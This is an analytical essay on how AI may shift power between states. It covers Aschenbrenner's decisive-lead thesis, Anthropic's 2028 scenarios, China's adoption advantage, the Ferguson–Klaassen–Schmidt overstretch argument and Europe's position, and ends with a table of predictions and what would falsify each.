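Daniels and Chang's 2021 study named several kinds of state that AI might favour, and after five years we can judge some of its claims. The study was right about compute, since American and allied control of chipmaking technology is still the main reason China has so few advanced chips.

Their emphasis on scientists has held up less well, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which makes the number of researchers a weaker measure of how much research a country can do. The emphasis looked sound for a while, since most of the world's top AI researchers worked in American organisations in 2022, compared with about 12 percent in Chinese ones, according to Negele and colleagues.

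Daniels and Chang also expected ageing countries to benefit if they had the technology, and thought medium-sized powers might adapt quickly. Singapore and the Emirates have adopted AI faster than the large powers, but they rely on imported chips. Japan and South Korea have robots and shrinking workforces, but nobody has yet shown that AI has made up for missing soldiers or workers on a national scale. The idea that authoritarian states would gain from their huge collections of data has the weakest support. Those records are more useful for policing than for training frontier models, and Chinese developers complain about a shortage of chips, not data.

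### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive American lead

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known predictions. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that billions of automated scientists could then advance military technology by a century in less than a decade, and that a state one or two years ahead would have "complete dominance" over the rest. He also argued that China's rulers might take the lead if the United States did not.

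His main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

The comparison depends on how fast research goes. If a decade brought a century of progress, ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the gap in 1991. A seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, would equal about six years of ordinary progress, compared with seven months at today's speed.

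Negele and colleagues report that critics of the analogy also blame Iraq's defeat on poor training, weak command, low morale and diplomatic isolation. The military analyst Stephen Biddle made a similar argument in 1996. He pointed out that American marines using 1960s tanks also lost very few of them, which suggests that Iraqi mistakes mattered as much as new equipment. The coalition had also spent decades building its weapons. A superintelligent AI might design a better drone in an afternoon, but the leading state would still need to make millions of them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this, so the prediction depends on physical automation as well as research.

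The essays go further and claim that the leading state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. This is their least convincing claim because, as James Fearon argues, the rival could use decoys and nobody can rehearse the attack.

Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete. He predicted that it would build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, make good enough chips with older equipment, and steal American algorithms or even finished models. His prediction about chips looks wrong so far, because Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. He was more accurate about copying, which has helped keep Chinese models within months of the frontier.

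Beliefs like Aschenbrenner's affect policy whether or not they are true. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. If Chinese leaders come to share that belief, they will have more reason to race, even if a small lead proves to be worth little.

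### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a group of democracies to lead. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes an early version of the strategy, in which democracies would use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies not to attack them. AI would then help people in the autocracies get around censorship and eventually bring about democratic reforms themselves.

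Anthropic's more recent *2028* (2026) makes a narrower prediction, describing two possible situations two years ahead. In the first, American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months and the gap is growing, so China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This requires the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and prevent distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In the second, the US government does none of this, and China stays a few months behind or catches up.

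A rough calculation suggests where the 12 to 24 months could come from. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the world total grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, China now has roughly as much compute as the United States had 20 months ago. If compute alone determined quality, Chinese models would be about 20 months behind, but the measured gap is closer to seven months, presumably because of copying, distillation and good engineering. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute to 11, which implies a gap of about two years.

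So the predicted lead is plausible if Chinese companies are catching up mostly through distillation and evasion, as Anthropic believes, and much less plausible if they are doing it through their engineers' own ideas. Nobody outside those companies can measure well how much each contributes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because controls on China would hold back its competitors.

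The politics are uncertain as well. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI develops far faster than political institutions respond, which is a reason to doubt that Washington will meet the conditions in time. Washington has loosened some chip controls. Ben Buchanan, who shaped the Biden administration's AI strategy, and Tantum Collins warn in *Foreign Affairs* that the American way of developing AI is reaching limits that could erode the country's dominance. They want a new bargain between the government and technology companies.

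In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would let China "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but raises the more basic questions of what the lead would be in, how large it would have to be and how long it would last. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival had better drones and more of them, because drones also require minerals, factories, trained crews and a way to reach the battlefield. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes in the passages about China that it will obey the state that owns it.

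A large lead could even make the leader less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and arm in response. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to be 24 months ahead in 2028, they might see 2027 as their last chance to act against Taiwan or American data centres. Amodei would answer that a Chinese lead is more dangerous still. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an American lead would be stable.

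### China's case through factories and wide use

China could gain an advantage with a slightly weaker model by using it more widely. Anthropic considers this possibility in its less favourable scenario for 2028, in which China's government has pushed AI into companies, public services and the armed forces faster than democracies have. In that scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap data centres and good enough models across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

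Charles Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that AI will change the basis of military power, and that much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their industry and defence production. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. In a long war that used up thousands of drones a day, a country that could replace its losses might beat one with better software.

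How far wide use can make up for a weaker model depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose that companies in two countries give AI work like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Judging by the best scores on that index, a country whose models were four months behind in November 2026 would have had to use AI about 2.6 times as widely as the leader to get the same amount of work done. A country 13 months behind would have had to use it more than 16 times as widely, which is impossible once the leader uses AI for more than a sixteenth of its work.

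This seriously weakens the case for China if progress continues at that speed and the gap grows as Anthropic hopes. The case is much stronger if progress slows, or for work such as inspecting car parts, where a small and slightly old model is good enough. But wide use also takes compute. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, therefore argues in Foreign Affairs that America's largest advantage is in compute rather than in models. China could plan very well for using AI in every factory and still have too few chips to do it.

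### Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt on overstretch

The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt think the United States and China could both exhaust themselves. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of much of their October 2026 essay. They call the United States and China AI empires because everyone else will depend on the two countries' models, chips and capital. They argue that empires more often run out of money or loyalty than fall to a rival. Being able to pay for the race to AGI may therefore matter more than finishing it first.

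In their account, the United States and China have opposite weaknesses: the United States has an ageing electricity grid and few of the minerals it needs, while China lacks advanced chips. American companies raise money from investors, while China relies on state banks and debt.

The essay proposes a trilemma in which a great power can hardly afford more than two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. Britain is the main example. Its naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, partly because of the arms race with Germany that followed the launch of HMS Dreadnought. The government was introducing old-age pensions in the same period. By 1945 Britain's public debt was about 249 percent of GDP, and it gave up much of its empire while building a welfare state. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than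 the $874 billion it spent on defence.

The economist Andrew Watt objects that debts in a country's own currency are not a crushing burden, because the state issues the money it owes. Britain after 1945, by contrast, owed a great deal in dollars, which it could not print. Watt separates financial limits from real ones, such as a shortage of engineers or power stations. This is a good objection to the figures for interest payments, but it does not completely remove the trilemma, because electricians who are wiring a data centre are not available to wire a hospital.

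Growth could also relax the limit. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year and pays 4 percent interest, while its taxes cover the rest of its spending. If the economy grows by 4 percent in money terms, the debt stays at 100 percent of GDP. If AI raises growth to 7 percent, the debt falls by almost 3 points of GDP a year, unless interest rates rise too. Overstretch is therefore most likely if the spending on AI comes years before the benefits. American companies pay for most of the country's data centres, so even then their shareholders and lenders would lose money before the government did.

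The theory gives no date or threshold, which makes it harder to test. Ferguson's working paper *AI and Global Security* (2026) does list things to count, including compute for running models, advanced chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and elite engineers. The October essay also warns that Taiwan's chip industry could lead to war, and suggests arms control for models that are too capable at cyberattacks or biological design. The three admit that such limits would be hard to verify.

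### Europe and other middle powers

Most countries will build neither the leading models nor the chips. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) warns that competition between the United States and China could leave most of these countries behind. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that they also have little say in how others build, test and govern the technology. Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access and on what terms. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready for it.

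Their report reviews about 300 publications, all in English and none later than November 2025, so it misses the rapid progress of 2026. It found that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. Only about 8 percent of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, and about another 8 percent worked in Britain. Approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average. The European Union plans to have three to five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027 or 2028. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, five sites of the minimum size would have about 7 percent of Stanford's 2026 figure for the world's compute, but the world total more than triples every year.

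Europe's best source of leverage is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. The laser alone in one of these machines has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build a rival machine and failed. Yet Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this monopoly against the United States. ASML depends on its American laser division, American law covers many products that contain American technology, and Europe relies on the United States for defence and cloud computing. If the Netherlands stopped servicing machines in Taiwan, it would also cut off chips that European companies need. Using ASML more aggressively against China would invite retaliation and give Beijing another reason to replace ASML's machines.

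The other source of leverage is the European market, with about 440 million people and 17 percent of world GDP. AI companies want those customers, especially if a single training run costs hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, as some projections suggest. Most leading companies have already signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. The EU could ask for guaranteed access to models in return for market access, much as it made Switzerland accept free movement of people. But the Biden administration's short-lived rules on AI exports would have limited chip sales to 18 EU members, so an alliance with Washington may count for little once it treats AI as a security matter.

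The pessimists may underestimate how much customers gain from competition. If American and Chinese companies both want to sell to Brazil or Indonesia, either government can use one side's offer to get better terms from the other. Buyers that have chips to run them can also fall back on open-weight models, which no supplier can take away. Watt asks whether Europe could concentrate on using AI while keeping control of other things the AI powers need, so that its dependence would not be fatal. That seems more realistic than trying to match American spending, though it works only while the best models are for sale. If one state kept them for itself, or if the freely available models fell several years behind, customers would have much less bargaining power.

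Middle powers also differ widely. South Korea is probably in the strongest position, because AI chips need the memory it makes and its factories already use more robots per worker than any other country's. Japan has similar industrial strengths and supplies many chipmaking materials. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. India has a vast number of users, and engineers it trained make up 28 percent of Ireland's AI workforce and 13 percent of Germany's. It could gain a lot if more of them stayed. The Emirates can buy compute quickly, but they need American permission and protection from Iranian drones. Segal points out that companies could also cut off weaker states' access to data, compute or models in a dispute.

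Several of these countries could become much richer from AI without gaining influence over the United States or China. They would gain power mainly over their own populations and over poorer neighbours that adopted AI more slowly.

### The predictions compared

The table lists the main predictions with the evidence that would count against each. Where a prediction came without a clear test, the last column gives one.

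| Who | Prediction | Kind of power | By when | Condition | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations survey | 54% expect frontier AI to spread to dozens of actors, 46% expect it to stay with two or three | Ability to build AI | 2035 | None stated | For each group, a count of frontier developers in 2035 that matches the other's answer |
| Situational Awareness | The state that leads in superintelligence can defeat any rival | Military | Around 2030 | Very fast research and robot factories; the US protects its secrets | A state leads by a year or more and rivals can still deter it |
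| Anthropic, on a US lead | American models lead by 12–24 months | Technological, then military and economic | 2028 | Tighter controls on chips and distillation | Controls tighten and Chinese models stay within a few months |
| Anthropic, on China | China gains more from slightly weaker models | Economic, military and influence abroad | 2028 | Fast adoption, enough chips and a small gap in models | China uses AI more widely, but productivity and military output grow no faster than in the US |
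| Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt | The costs of the race strain both AI powers | Economic and worldwide reach | No date | Costs grow faster than the returns from AI | Both keep their technology, military commitments and welfare without a debt crisis |
| CNAS | AGI does not bring dominance automatically | Economic, military and political | After AGI | A state must find useful and affordable tasks for it | One state gains AGI and rivals give way before it is in wide use |
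| Negele and colleagues | Europe depends on foreign AGI or falls behind | Economic and bargaining power | 2030–2040 or earlier | Europe does not prepare | Europe secures reliable access on good terms without new policies |
| Winter-Levy and Leicht | Most countries could fall behind | Economic and bargaining power | No date | The US and China keep control of the technology | Countries without frontier AI catch up in income and can switch suppliers freely |
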